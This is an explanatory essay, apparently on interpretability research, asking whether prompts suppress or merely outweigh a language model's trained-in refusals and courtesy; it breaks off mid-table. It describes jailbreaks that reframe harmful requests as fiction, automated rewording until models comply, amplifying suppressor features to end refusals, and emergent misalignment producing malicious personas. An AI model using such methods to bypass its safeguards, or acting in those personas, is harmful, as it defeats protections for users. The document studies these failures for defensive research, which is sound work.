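# Whether a language model's trained-in safety and politeness are suppressed by context or merely unused

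## How trained-in behaviour can disappear under a prompt

A trained-in behaviour is a disposition that fine-tuning, the later stage of a language model's training, added or strengthened. Examples include refusing harmful requests, adding warnings and staying courteous. These behaviours are fairly dependable in ordinary use, but they disappear under some prompts even though the model's weights (the numbers that training set) have not changed. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 32 harmful requests on two leading models of that year, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. When the requests were made plainly, GPT-4 complied with one and Claude v1.3 with none. The researchers then tried 28 ways of altering the prompts, and for every request at least one altered version succeeded against each model.

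A failing context is a prompt under which a trained-in behaviour does not appear when it normally would. Since only the prompt differs, the explanation must lie in what the prompt did inside the model. Other active parts of the network may have suppressed the behaviour. The behaviour may have been active but scored lower than another continuation. Or the prompt may have contained nothing to trigger it. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces text and of the tools researchers use to look inside one.

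### From a predictor of text to an assistant

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of documents to predict how each one continues from its opening. A base model is one that has had only this pre-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum discussion well means simulating the people in it, with their goals, personalities and writing styles.

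A base model continues a document plausibly rather than answering a user. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, which received an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. If the document is rude, a plausible continuation is rude as well.

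Developers turn such a predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it. In Lambert's account, instruction tuning first teaches the model the format of questions and answers. Preference tuning then adjusts its style and trains in preferences that people find hard to write down as rules. People compare replies, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and they adjust the language model until its replies score well. A newer method rewards answers that a program can check. Safety training, as Wei and colleagues describe it, typically also draws on preferences, whether from people or from other AI systems. All of this training keeps the predictor but changes which continuations it makes likely.

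To the model, the conversation itself is also just text to continue. Software uses a chat template to convert the messages into one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads, with special tokens marking whose turn it is and where the assistant's reply begins. Two chat models built from the same base model may need different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for language models. Without the tokens that open the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Developers fine-tune on dialogues in this format, so a trained-in behaviour might come to depend on the markers.

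### Probabilities and log-odds

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that a chat window hides this process, because the reply looks like a single block of text. The opening words of a reply matter a good deal because the rest of the reply is a continuation of them.

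The probability of a token is proportional to *e* raised to its logit. For two tokens *a* and *b* with logits *z*ₐ and *z*ᵦ, the constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

ln(*p*ₐ / *p*ᵦ) = *z*ₐ − *z*ᵦ.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of *a* against *b*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Log-odds can also compare two kinds of continuation, such as courteous and rude replies. If a reply is courteous with probability *p* and rude with probability 1 − *p*, the log-odds of a courteous reply are *L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*L*). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, +3 to about 0.95, and −3 to about 0.05.

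Log-odds are useful because contributions to them add up, at least approximately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that a model's final state is the sum of its components' outputs, and that each component can easily add a fixed amount to the difference between two logits. The resulting change in probability depends on the other contributions. Adding 2 to one logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The additivity is imperfect because the model rescales its state along the way and some components' outputs depend on those of others, but Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than any other single measure.

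### Looking inside the model and intervening

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and position an activation. Each layer's attention mechanism brings in information from earlier positions in the text, but never from later ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into logits.

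A direction is a line in this space of vectors along which the model's state varies with some property, such as whether it will refuse. To find one, researchers usually record the model's activations on many harmful requests and many harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. The position of a new activation along the resulting line is a measure of the property. A more detailed method splits each activation into features, the units of a learned dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, whereas individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of up to 30 million features, of which only a hundred or so are active at any one token position. These dictionaries leave part of the activation unexplained, and can leave most of it unexplained for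 unusual text. When the model refused one garbled request, the researchers could not trace where the refusal had come from.

Readings of this kind show what information is present. To learn what the model uses, researchers intervene, for example by ablation, which removes a component or a direction from the computation by setting it to zero or to its average value to see what changes. A small change does not prove that the component was unused, because backup components sometimes compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which backup components restored about 70 per cent of what the ablation had removed.

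Steering changes an activation *v* to *v* + *m*·*d*, where *d* is a direction and *m* sets the strength and sign of the change. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in a persona it rarely adopts by default, such as a moral nihilist, while also steering it along the matching direction. A formula that adds the two influences in log-odds predicted the model's answers on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also explains why a slightly longer prompt can suddenly flip the behaviour, since a small change in log-odds shifts the probability most when the chances are near even.

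Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those recorded in another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two unfinished sentences, one about where the Eiffel Tower is and one about where the Colosseum is. The researcher records the activations from the first sentence, then runs the second with one of them copied in. If the model now says the Colosseum is in Paris, that activation was enough to change the answer. The two sentences are contrast prompts, meaning they differ in one controlled respect so that a change in behaviour can be traced to it.

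Patching from a run where the behaviour appears into a run where it fails tests whether the patched part is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs that part. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two results are not symmetric. If a refusal required two components at once, restoring only one would not bring it back, but damaging either one would break it.

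### A courteous assistant and a rude quarrel

An assistant can be courteous in nearly every conversation, as its developers trained it to be, and still produce insults under some prompts. For example, a user might give it an unfinished transcript of a forum quarrel in which two people insult each other over how to prune an apple tree, and the assistant might continue it with another insult. This may not be a failure, since the user may have wanted a faithful continuation. But it is a simple, low-stakes case for examining whether the prompt suppressed the assistant's courtesy or merely left it unused.

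The courtesy component is whatever parts of the network raise the log-odds of courteous wording, whether a group of features, a direction or something more scattered. Courteous behaviour is suppressed if the input drives this component but other active parts of the model hold it down. It is outweighed if the component is active and raises the log-odds of courteous wording, but the rude continuation still scores higher. It is not triggered if the transcript gives the component little or no input, so that it stays inactive without anything holding it down. The word "unused" covers both outweighed and not triggered, where the behaviour is still available in the weights but has no decisive effect on this output. A suppressed behaviour is also still in the weights, but other parts of the model are actively working against its components.

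Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. In an ordinary conversation, the courtesy component adds 4 to the log-odds of a courteous reply over a rude one, and the surrounding text subtracts 1. The total is +3, which gives a 0.95 probability of courtesy. In the quarrel, the total is −2 and the probability drops to 0.12. At least three internal states would produce the 0.12 probability.

If courtesy is outweighed, the component still contributes +4, but the pull of the insults has grown to −6. If courtesy is suppressed, the input still drives the component at +4, but an inhibition of −4 from elsewhere in the network cancels that drive before the component produces any output, so a moderate pull of −2 determines the outcome. If courtesy is not triggered, the component receives neither drive nor inhibition, and the same pull of −2 acts alone, perhaps because the component responds to signs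 that the assistant is answering a person and a pasted transcript has none.

A researcher cannot tell from the output text which of these states the model was in. In either case, about 120 of a thousand sampled continuations would be courteous, and even the exact probabilities would not distinguish the two. The researcher can tell them apart only by changing something and measuring again.

| State in the quarrel | Drive | Inhibition | Pull of the text | Total | Total after ablating the courtesy component | Total after releasing the inhibition | Total after supplying the missing cue |
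|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | +4 | 0 | −6 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Suppressed | +4 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Not triggered | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

Ablating the courtesy component changes the total only in the outweighed case, because that is the only case in which the component contributes anything. There the total log-odds of a courteous continuation fall from −2 to −6, a drop as large as the whole contribution of the courtesy training. A researcher who reads only a few samples can easily miss this, because the share of courteous continuations falls from 12 per cent to about a quarter of 1 per cent, and most of the text is rude both before and after.

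Ablating whatever inhibits the component changes only the suppressed case. The drive is already present there, so the total rises to +2 and courtesy returns with probability 0.88. The inhibitor is hard to find because a silent feature looks much the same whether the input fails to drive it or other active features hold it below its threshold. Swain and Dutta (2026) set out to measure this distinction in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams of a model's computation include only active features by default, so the diagrams omit features that are silent for either reason.

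If politeness disappeared because nothing triggered it, supplying the missing cue brings it back. The researcher might keep the transcript as it is and add the markers that open an assistant's turn, or a sentence making it clear that a person is waiting for a reply. If the cue restores the usual drive of +4, the total becomes +2. This result distinguishes politeness that wasn't triggered from politeness that was triggered but outweighed only if the cue does nothing else. A sentence that also weakened the pull of the insults would help in both cases.

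Steering, however, cannot distinguish between the three cases. Adding +4 along the courtesy direction, after the point where any inhibition acts, moves all three from −2 to +2. Restoring a behaviour by steering therefore gives no evidence of why it disappeared. A real model may also combine these cases. For example, a drive of +3, an inhibition of −1 and a pull of −4 also add up to −2.

### Why the answer matters

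Wei and colleagues addressed an earlier version of this question by distinguishing two ways that safety training can fail. In competing objectives, a model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflicts with its safety training. In mismatched generalisation, safety training fails to extend to a kind of input that the model can otherwise handle. The first corresponds roughly to the outweighed case and the second to the not-triggered case, though Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models' internals and had to argue from behaviour.

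They also noted that the two failures need different remedies. In their view, competing objectives will not go away as models grow, because the conflict is part of what developers optimise. They say GPT-4 builds on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training objective includes terms that reward staying close to the base model, and so trades safety against prediction from the start. Mismatched generalisation may get worse with scale. GPT-4 could follow requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, and it complied with some that it would have refused in plain English. They recommended safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

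In the apple-tree quarrel, a developer could waste a lot of effort on the wrong remedy. Suppose that more training of the usual kind raises the courtesy component's drive from +4 to +7 wherever the component receives input. An outweighed courtesy then goes from −2 to +1, and the share of courteous continuations rises from 12 to 73 per cent. A courtesy that the transcript never triggered stays at −2, because there was no drive to strengthen, and the remedy is training on a wider range of contexts. For a suppressed courtesy, the result depends on whether the inhibition is fixed or grows with the drive, and weakening the inhibitor might work better.

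Developers seldom know which of these situations they are in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards added after initial training may not generalise to all inputs, such as prompts in languages that were uncommon in the training data. Such a failure looks like a behaviour that the context did not trigger. But a refusal that was active but too weak could produce the same failure, and the two problems would need different training data.

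The answer also affects what we can conclude about fine-tuning. If most failing contexts simply do not trigger the behaviour, then training produced a habit tied to a certain setting, and good results in that setting are weak evidence about others. If the behaviour is usually outweighed, training produced something more general but of limited strength. Frequent suppression would suggest that the behaviour carries over to the new context but is cancelled by other mechanisms, some of which may date from pre-training. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning builds on mechanisms the model already has. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used a feature dictionary trained only on a base model to find directions that track whether the model recognises the person or thing under discussion. Steering along these directions changed whether the fine-tuned chat model declined to answer, which suggests that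 chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. These refusals concerned ignorance rather than harm, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to safety training.

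## The view that context suppresses the behaviour

The view that a prompt can suppress trained-in behaviour starts from a model's inactive features. On any one prompt, these make up about 99 per cent of the features in a learned dictionary, and most methods for reading a model's state ignore them. Swain and Dutta argue that some are safety features, which refusal depends on, and that these are inactive because active features hold them below threshold, not because the input fails to drive them.

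In their illustration, a model refuses a harmful request made plainly but complies when the same request is presented as fiction. The fictional framing activates storytelling features, which inhibit the safety feature. No feature that favours harm becomes active. The quarrel over the apple tree would work the same way if features for hostile argument inhibited the courtesy component.

Language models contain inhibition of this kind. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default in conversation, and features for a familiar person or topic inhibit them. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact requested, the inhibition can still occur, and the model makes up an answer. A similar mechanism could explain failures to refuse harmful requests.

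### A score for suppressed features

Swain and Dutta used transcoders, dictionaries that reproduce the computation of one block of a layer as a sum of sparse features. Each feature has an encoder vector *e*, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector *d*, which it adds to the residual stream when it is active. If *r* is the residual stream at a token position, the feature's activation is the dot product *e*·*r*, or zero if that product is below a threshold.

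An earlier feature can therefore inhibit a later one through the residual stream. If the earlier feature's decoder points against the later feature's encoder, their dot product is negative, and greater activity in the earlier feature lowers the activation of the later one. Swain and Dutta call the earlier feature a suppressor. Their score, which they name Counterfactual Activation Potential, is

score = *z*(encoder alignment) × *z*(suppression strength) × safety criticality.

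Encoder alignment measures how strongly the input drives the feature. It is the dot product of the feature's encoder with the residual stream, averaged over the positions in a prompt. Suppression strength is the total inhibition reaching the feature, calculated as the sum, over active suppressors, of each one's activation times the size of its negative connection to the feature. Both can be calculated even when the feature is inactive. Safety criticality is the fraction of refused requests on which the feature was active that the model complies with once the researchers ablate the feature by setting it to zero.

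Swain and Dutta measure the first two factors, marked *z*, in standard deviations from the average for that model's critical features. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring feature was 1.42 standard deviations above average in alignment and 1.20 above in suppression, and ablating it turned about half of the refusals into compliance. Its score is 1.42 × 1.20 × 0.499, or 0.85.

The score multiplies three factors so that a feature will score highly only if all three are high. Standardising partly defeats this purpose, because it makes below-average values negative, and two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. One feature in Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT scored 0.35 even though its alignment and suppression were both about 0.7 standard deviations below average. A positive score therefore doesn't establish that a feature is unusually suppressed.

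Encoder alignment also has a problem as a measure of drive. The residual stream already includes whatever the suppressors have added to it, so the dot product gives the drive that remains after inhibition. In the invented example of the suppressed courtesy component, a drive of +4 and an inhibition of −4 would give an encoder alignment of 0, the same as for a component that the input never drove. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need to measure the positive input before subtracting the inhibition.

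### From thousands of features to fifty

Swain and Dutta tested five small open models. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B-IT are instruction-tuned, while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B are base models. Each model received about 86,000 harmful and harmless prompts from a public collection, and another language model labelled the replies as benign, refused or compliant with a harmful request. Two further models, used as a check, agreed with at least 93 per cent of its labels for harmful compliance.

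The researchers looked for features that were more active, and more consistently so, on refused prompts than on benign ones, because ablating every feature would have taken far too long. Qwen3-8B's dictionary alone has about 5.9 million. They kept 50 candidates per model and ablated them one at a time. Depending on the model, between 78 and 100 per cent of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when ablated. Ablating the most critical feature produced compliance in 82.5 per cent of trials. When the researchers repeated the search with a different set of harmful prompts, 33 of the 39 critical features in Gemma-3-4B-IT were ones they had already found.

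These ablations establish that refusal depends on certain features while they are active. Swain and Dutta compared prompts to test the separate question of whether a prompt ever suppresses those features.

### Comparing a refused request with a reframed one

For each feature in the comparison, the researchers took harmful requests that the model had refused. They used a second language model as an automated attacker to reword each request until the target model complied. The rewording might present the request as fiction or teaching material, but the content requested stayed the same. The researchers then compared the feature's activation and suppression strength on the two versions.

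In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features lost activation while suppression on them rose to between 1.9 and 3.3 times its original level. The two most critical features lost more than half their activation. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, where suppression on one feature quadrupled and its activation fell by 80 per cent. The table sorts the ten features tested in each model by what happened to them.

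| Model | Activation fell, suppression rose | Activation fell, suppression did not rise | Activation did not fall, suppression rose | Activation did not fall, suppression did not rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B (base) | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

In the three instruction-tuned models, suppression increased on 19 of the 20 features that lost activation and decreased on 8 of the 10 that gained it, as one would expect if the suppressors were responsible. In the base model, suppression rose at least threefold on every feature, but only three lost activation. Swain and Dutta explain that some of the others become active only while the model is writing its reply, and that some respond to the greater length and structure of the reworded prompts. Even so, greater suppression in that model did not reliably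 come with lower activation.

The design also favours the result to some extent. For each feature, the researchers chose refused requests on which it was especially active. The feature will tend to be less active on almost any other wording, and suppressors that happened to be weakly active will tend to be more active. Swain and Dutta compare the refused requests only with rewordings that got the model to comply. Rewordings that failed to change the model's answer would make a good control, and in Gemma-2-2B, 321 of 503 attempts failed. If suppression rose just as much in those, it would reflect the rewording and would not explain the compliance.

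A ratio also doesn't show how much of the lost activation is due to the suppressors. One feature in Qwen3-8B fell from 51.7 to 20.9, a loss of about 31, as its suppression rose 3.2-fold. If suppression started at 14, its increase would explain the whole loss, but if it started at 1, the increase would explain only about 2, and most of the loss would come from weaker drive.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, reached the opposite conclusion. They paired 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat with harmless prompts and found no association between an attack's success and the number of features that lost activation (correlation −0.13, *p* = 0.50). They infer that successful attacks bypass safety features without deactivating them. But only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded, and the count was zero for 23 pairs. The count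 also covered features active on the harmless prompt, such as a question about cooking, and there is little reason to expect many safety features among those. The result is therefore weak evidence against Swain and Dutta, who compared two versions of the same harmful request.

### Strengthening the suppressors directly

Keeping the prompt fixed avoids most of the problems of comparing two wordings. Swain and Dutta took requests that a model refused and found the active features that suppressed one safety feature. They then multiplied the activations of these suppressors by two, four or eight. As a control, they multiplied the activations of randomly chosen active features from the same layers by eight.

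| Intervention | Change in the safety feature's activation | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

Their best evidence is that strengthening the suppressors lowered the activity of the safety feature and made compliance more common, with the wording of the request unchanged. The random features had much less effect. The size of the drop in activation also roughly matches the comparison of prompts. Doubling the suppressors cut activation by 24 per cent on average, and the two features in Qwen3-8B whose suppression about doubled under the attack lost 18 and 28 per cent. The two whose suppression rose a little more than threefold lost 55 and 60 per cent, which is more than the intervention produced even at four times the normal level. Weaker drive may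 account for the difference, although the match can only be approximate because it compares averages with individual features.

Doubling the inhibition reduced activation by 24 per cent, and multiplying it by eight reduced activation by an average of only 42 per cent. If inhibition simply subtracted from a feature's activation, the eightfold increase should have reduced it to zero. Perhaps some features respond strongly and others hardly at all, or perhaps other parts of the model compensate.

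The suppressors also affect the rest of the network. A storytelling feature at eight times its normal strength may inhibit several safety features besides the one being studied, and may directly favour a continuation in the style of a story. The random features control for the size of the disturbance but not for these other effects. A more specific test would strengthen the suppressors while fixing the safety feature at its original activation. If compliance still rose, something other than the loss of that feature would have caused the rise. The experiment shows that strengthening a safety feature's suppressors can end a refusal in up to 29 per cent of cases, but it is less clear that the loss of that one feature is the cause.

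### Attempts to bring refusal back

If a prompt works by suppressing refusal, removing the suppression should restore it. Swain and Dutta tested this in two ways on prompts that had already led a model to comply. Weakening the suppressors raised the safety feature's activation but did not reliably restore the refusal. Setting the feature directly to the activation it had on the original request, which the model had refused, restored the refusal in 27 of 182 cases (15 per cent).

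The features that mattered most under ablation were not the best at restoring refusal. Of the ten features tested, the one with the second-highest criticality (0.82) restored no refusals, while the one with the lowest (0.49) restored 30 per cent.

Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features at once, so removing any one of them can break it, but restoring one does not help while the attack is still disrupting the others. This is a reasonable defence because a behaviour that needs several parts is easier to break than to restore. Evidence on the redundancy of refusal components is also relevant. But restoring one feature would also fail if refusal were outweighed. The feature might contribute to refusal as strongly as before, but the new framing might have made compliance so much more likely that the model still complies. A better test would be to release the suppressors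 of many safety features together. Refusal should return if those features were broadly suppressed, but stay absent if it was outweighed.

One result from Gemma-3-4B-IT fits the view that refusal is outweighed better than the view that it is suppressed. The feature most critical to refusal, whose ablation ended 82.5 per cent of refusals, became 16 per cent more active under the successful attacks, and the suppression on it fell slightly. Swain and Dutta take this to mean that a feature can be necessary for refusal without being the one that an attack suppresses. They point out that five other features did lose activation as suppression rose. That may be right, but the feature that refusal most depended on was still active when the model complied.

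*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports successful reversals in a related setting. When researchers steered chat models towards a "compliant" persona, a character inclined to go along with the user, refusal disappeared. Removing the persona's contribution brought refusal back. So did reintroducing the refusal signal at the stage of processing where the persona acted on it, but reintroducing it earlier failed. This is what should happen if a behaviour is suppressed, since it remains available and returns once the inhibition is removed. However, the inhibition came from steering, and a prompt might not produce it. The result also suggests that attempts to restore a behaviour may sometimes fail because researchers reintroduce the signal too early, where the inhibition could cancel it again.

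### Refusal in models without safety training

Another weakness of the 15 per cent figure is that it comes from Gemma-2-2B, a base model. Nobody had fine-tuned that model to refuse anything, so the attacks did not remove a trained-in behaviour.

*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the base models tested refused 48 per cent of harmful requests, while chat models refused 90 per cent. Both refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. In two of the model families, chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that was already present. A commenter on the paper said that refusals are to be expected from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 base models because their developers did not train them on unfiltered web text. Findings about a base model's refusals could therefore carry over to its fine-tuned relatives.

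However, much of what Swain and Dutta count as refusal in Gemma-2-2B is hardly refusal. They say that the model refuses "by deflection or echo", meaning that it changes the subject or repeats the request. They print pairs of replies from before and after ablation, chosen to show the greatest contrast. In one pair, the prompt asks for pirated software, and neither reply refuses the request or fulfils it. The base model continues with a news story about a company accused of spying on its users. With a safety feature ablated, it writes about a company accused of selling fake software.

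For this reason, the results from the two base models should carry little weight for either view. In Gemma-2-2B, the high criticality scores and the failure to restore refusal are both weaker evidence about safety than they appear. The case for suppression rests mainly on the three instruction-tuned models, in which features lost activation as their suppressors became stronger. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, and one attack method produced all the reworded prompts.

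### An assistant persona that training made quieter

Fine-tuning provides a different kind of evidence. A model trained on bad advice about one narrow subject can become malicious on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this to features for unpleasant characters, above all a "toxic persona", which such training activates. Steering with these features could make a model misaligned or realign a misaligned one.

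In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour used a dictionary of 2 million features for GPT-4o to compare activations before and after training on bad advice. He picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most, then used steering to increase each one in the misaligned models. Several features made the models behave well again. Most of the ten most effective features related to answering questions, explaining things or giving advice, which OpenAI had trained the original model to do.

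Raising the feature whose activity had fallen furthest was the most effective, bringing misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. Incoherent answers also stayed below 1 per cent, whereas raising the other restoring features made the models less coherent. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature because of where it is active and how steering it changes the answers. On web pages, it responds most to instructional and explanatory writing. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and no other feature is as active there. Steering it upwards produces clear, neutral, practical advice, while steering it downwards produces whimsical and abstract answers.

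In the reverse experiment, lowering the restoring features in the original, well-behaved model did little to make it misaligned. Raising a misaligned persona feature did much more. Dupré la Tour concludes that misaligned personas drive bad behaviour, while assistant features protect against it.

The asymmetry is easier to understand in log-odds. Suppose that in the original model the assistant persona adds 3 to the log-odds of a benign answer and everything else adds 4. Without the persona the total is still +4, and the model gives a benign answer 98 per cent of the time. Suppose harmful training then reduces the persona's contribution to zero and activates a malicious persona that contributes −6. The total becomes −2, and only 12 per cent of answers are benign. Restoring the assistant persona's 3 would raise that to 73 per cent, and stronger steering would raise it further. On this account,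 losing the assistant persona makes a model more susceptible to bad behaviour, but some other influence has to produce that behaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open models. Harmful training reduced the activity of features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity, compared with harmless training on the same subjects. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, raising one feature linked to the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. In a Gemma model, raising a feature for politely expressed uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5 to 1.3 per cent. These features did not make the models more coherent, unlike the assistant persona feature in GPT-4o.

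All of these changes came from training, which altered the weights, so they don't show context suppressing anything. "Suppress" also has a looser meaning in this work. Dupré la Tour measured a drop in activity, which could have happened because the misaligned persona inhibits the assistant persona or because training weakened whatever used to drive the assistant persona. The success of steering cannot show which explanation is correct.

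Still, the findings support two parts of the case for suppression. Good behaviour can disappear almost entirely while the features that support it remain usable, and the activity of those features can fall as features for a different character become active. Dupré la Tour speculates that personas work this way in general, with a new one displacing the default. If a prompt can evoke a character as training does, it might suppress the assistant persona in a similar way. Research on an "Assistant Axis" examines how far conversations alone move a model away from its usual character.

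Examples in a prompt can also produce emergent misalignment without any change to the weights, as Vetter and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work. Researchers could use such prompts to test directly whether the examples suppress the assistant persona. If they do, the persona's feature should become less active as the examples accumulate, and it should recover when researchers leave the prompt unchanged but ablate the features that the examples activated.

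## The view that the behaviour is present but outweighed

A prompt can also outweigh a trained-in behaviour. The components that produce the behaviour stay as active as usual, but the prompt favours another reply more strongly. This explanation doesn't require the prompt to inhibit those components, and it follows naturally from the way developers fine-tune models.

### What the tuning objective implies

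When developers tune a model on preferences, they usually reward good replies and impose a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory and credits Ziegler and colleagues with bringing it to language models in 2019. If π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training, the developers try to maximise

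*J*(π) = E[*r*] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E[*r*] is the average reward of replies sampled from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the same replies. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to replies and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number β scales the penalty.

Both terms are averages over the same replies, so they combine into one:

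*J*(π) = β · E[ln(π₀ · *e*^(*r*/β) / π)].

The product π₀ · *e*^(*r*/β) is not a probability distribution, because its values for all possible replies do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, *Z*, makes it one:

π* = π₀ · *e*^(*r*/β) / *Z*.

Substituting π* into the objective gives *J*(π) = β ln *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the ideal tuned model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and π* as the updated belief.

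Ideal tuning multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Because this factor is never zero, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that harmful text the starting model could produce remains possible even after ideal tuning.

For two replies *a* and *b* to the same prompt, *Z* cancels and

ln(π*(*a*) / π*(*b*)) = ln(π₀(*a*) / π₀(*b*)) + (*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / β.

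The tuned model's log-odds of giving a courteous reply rather than a rude one are the starting model's log-odds plus a trained-in term, which is the difference in reward between the two replies divided by β. Suppose the reward is 0.4 higher for the courteous reply and β is 0.1. The trained-in term is then +4, which multiplies the odds of courtesy by about 55. If the starting model's log-odds are −1 in an ordinary conversation, the tuned model's are +3, and it is courteous 95 per cent of the time. If the starting model's log-odds are −6 in a quarrel, the tuned model's are −2, as in the outweighed version of the apple-tree example. Tuning adds the same +4 in the quarrel as in the conversation, raising the probability of courtesy from a quarter of 1 per cent to 12 per cent, but most replies are still rude.

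If this view is right, the tuned model should favour the trained-in reply more than the model it was tuned from does, by the usual margin in log-odds, even in contexts where the behaviour fails to appear. If the context had suppressed the behaviour, the two models should behave alike there, apart from any other effects of tuning. Researchers could check this without looking inside either model.

### Limits of the formula

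The formula describes an optimum, but training stops before reaching it. A model that differs from π* falls short of the best possible score by β · KL(π ‖ π*), according to the last version of the equation for *J*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early.

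A trained model can remain far from the optimum. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason with β, the weight of the penalty for diverging from the starting model, set to 0.001. At the optimum, a reward advantage of 1 would add 1,000 to the log-odds, and the starting model's probabilities would hardly matter. Yet in one of their best runs, the average reward rose only from 0.61 to 0.81 after 190 steps, and the divergence from the starting model remained tiny. The model presumably stayed close to its starting point because training was short, since the penalty was too small to hold it there. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that when β is zero, the starting model drops out of the objective altogether.

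A more serious limit for this question is that the formula applies only to the prompts developers used in training, because the objective averages rewards over those prompts. If none of them included a pasted quarrel, the objective doesn't determine how the tuned model should continue one. The trained-in term might carry over at full strength, or it might be zero.

Even where developers did give rewards, the difference in reward can depend on the prompt. For example, people judging continuations of a quarrel might prefer a convincing insult to a sudden apology, so training would have favoured rudeness in that context. The term can also vary when *a* and *b* stand for whole classes of reply, because it then depends on which courteous and rude replies the starting model tends to produce.

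The formula can also be made to fit any pair of models, since one can calculate ln(π/π₀) for each reply, multiply it by β and call the result a reward. The outweighed view therefore makes a substantive claim only if it adds that the trained-in term stays roughly the same across contexts.

The starting model in the formula has also usually been through instruction tuning, which the formula does not cover, rather than being the raw base model. Comparisons of word choice can measure the combined effects of instruction tuning and the later training that the formula describes.

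### How far tuning changes a model's choice of words

If tuning mostly shifts the odds between replies that were already likely, a tuned model should mostly choose words that its base model also ranked highly. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this by having a chat model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token.

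In the main comparison, between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the base model ranked 77.7 per cent of those tokens first and 92.2 per cent in its top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The models differed most near the start of a reply and less as it went on. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also reports that the difference between instruction-tuned and base models falls over the course of a reply and then stays low.

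Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on models tuned for reasoning. They compared supervised tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and receives rewards for them.

| Comparison with the base model | Base model's first choice | Second or third choice | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
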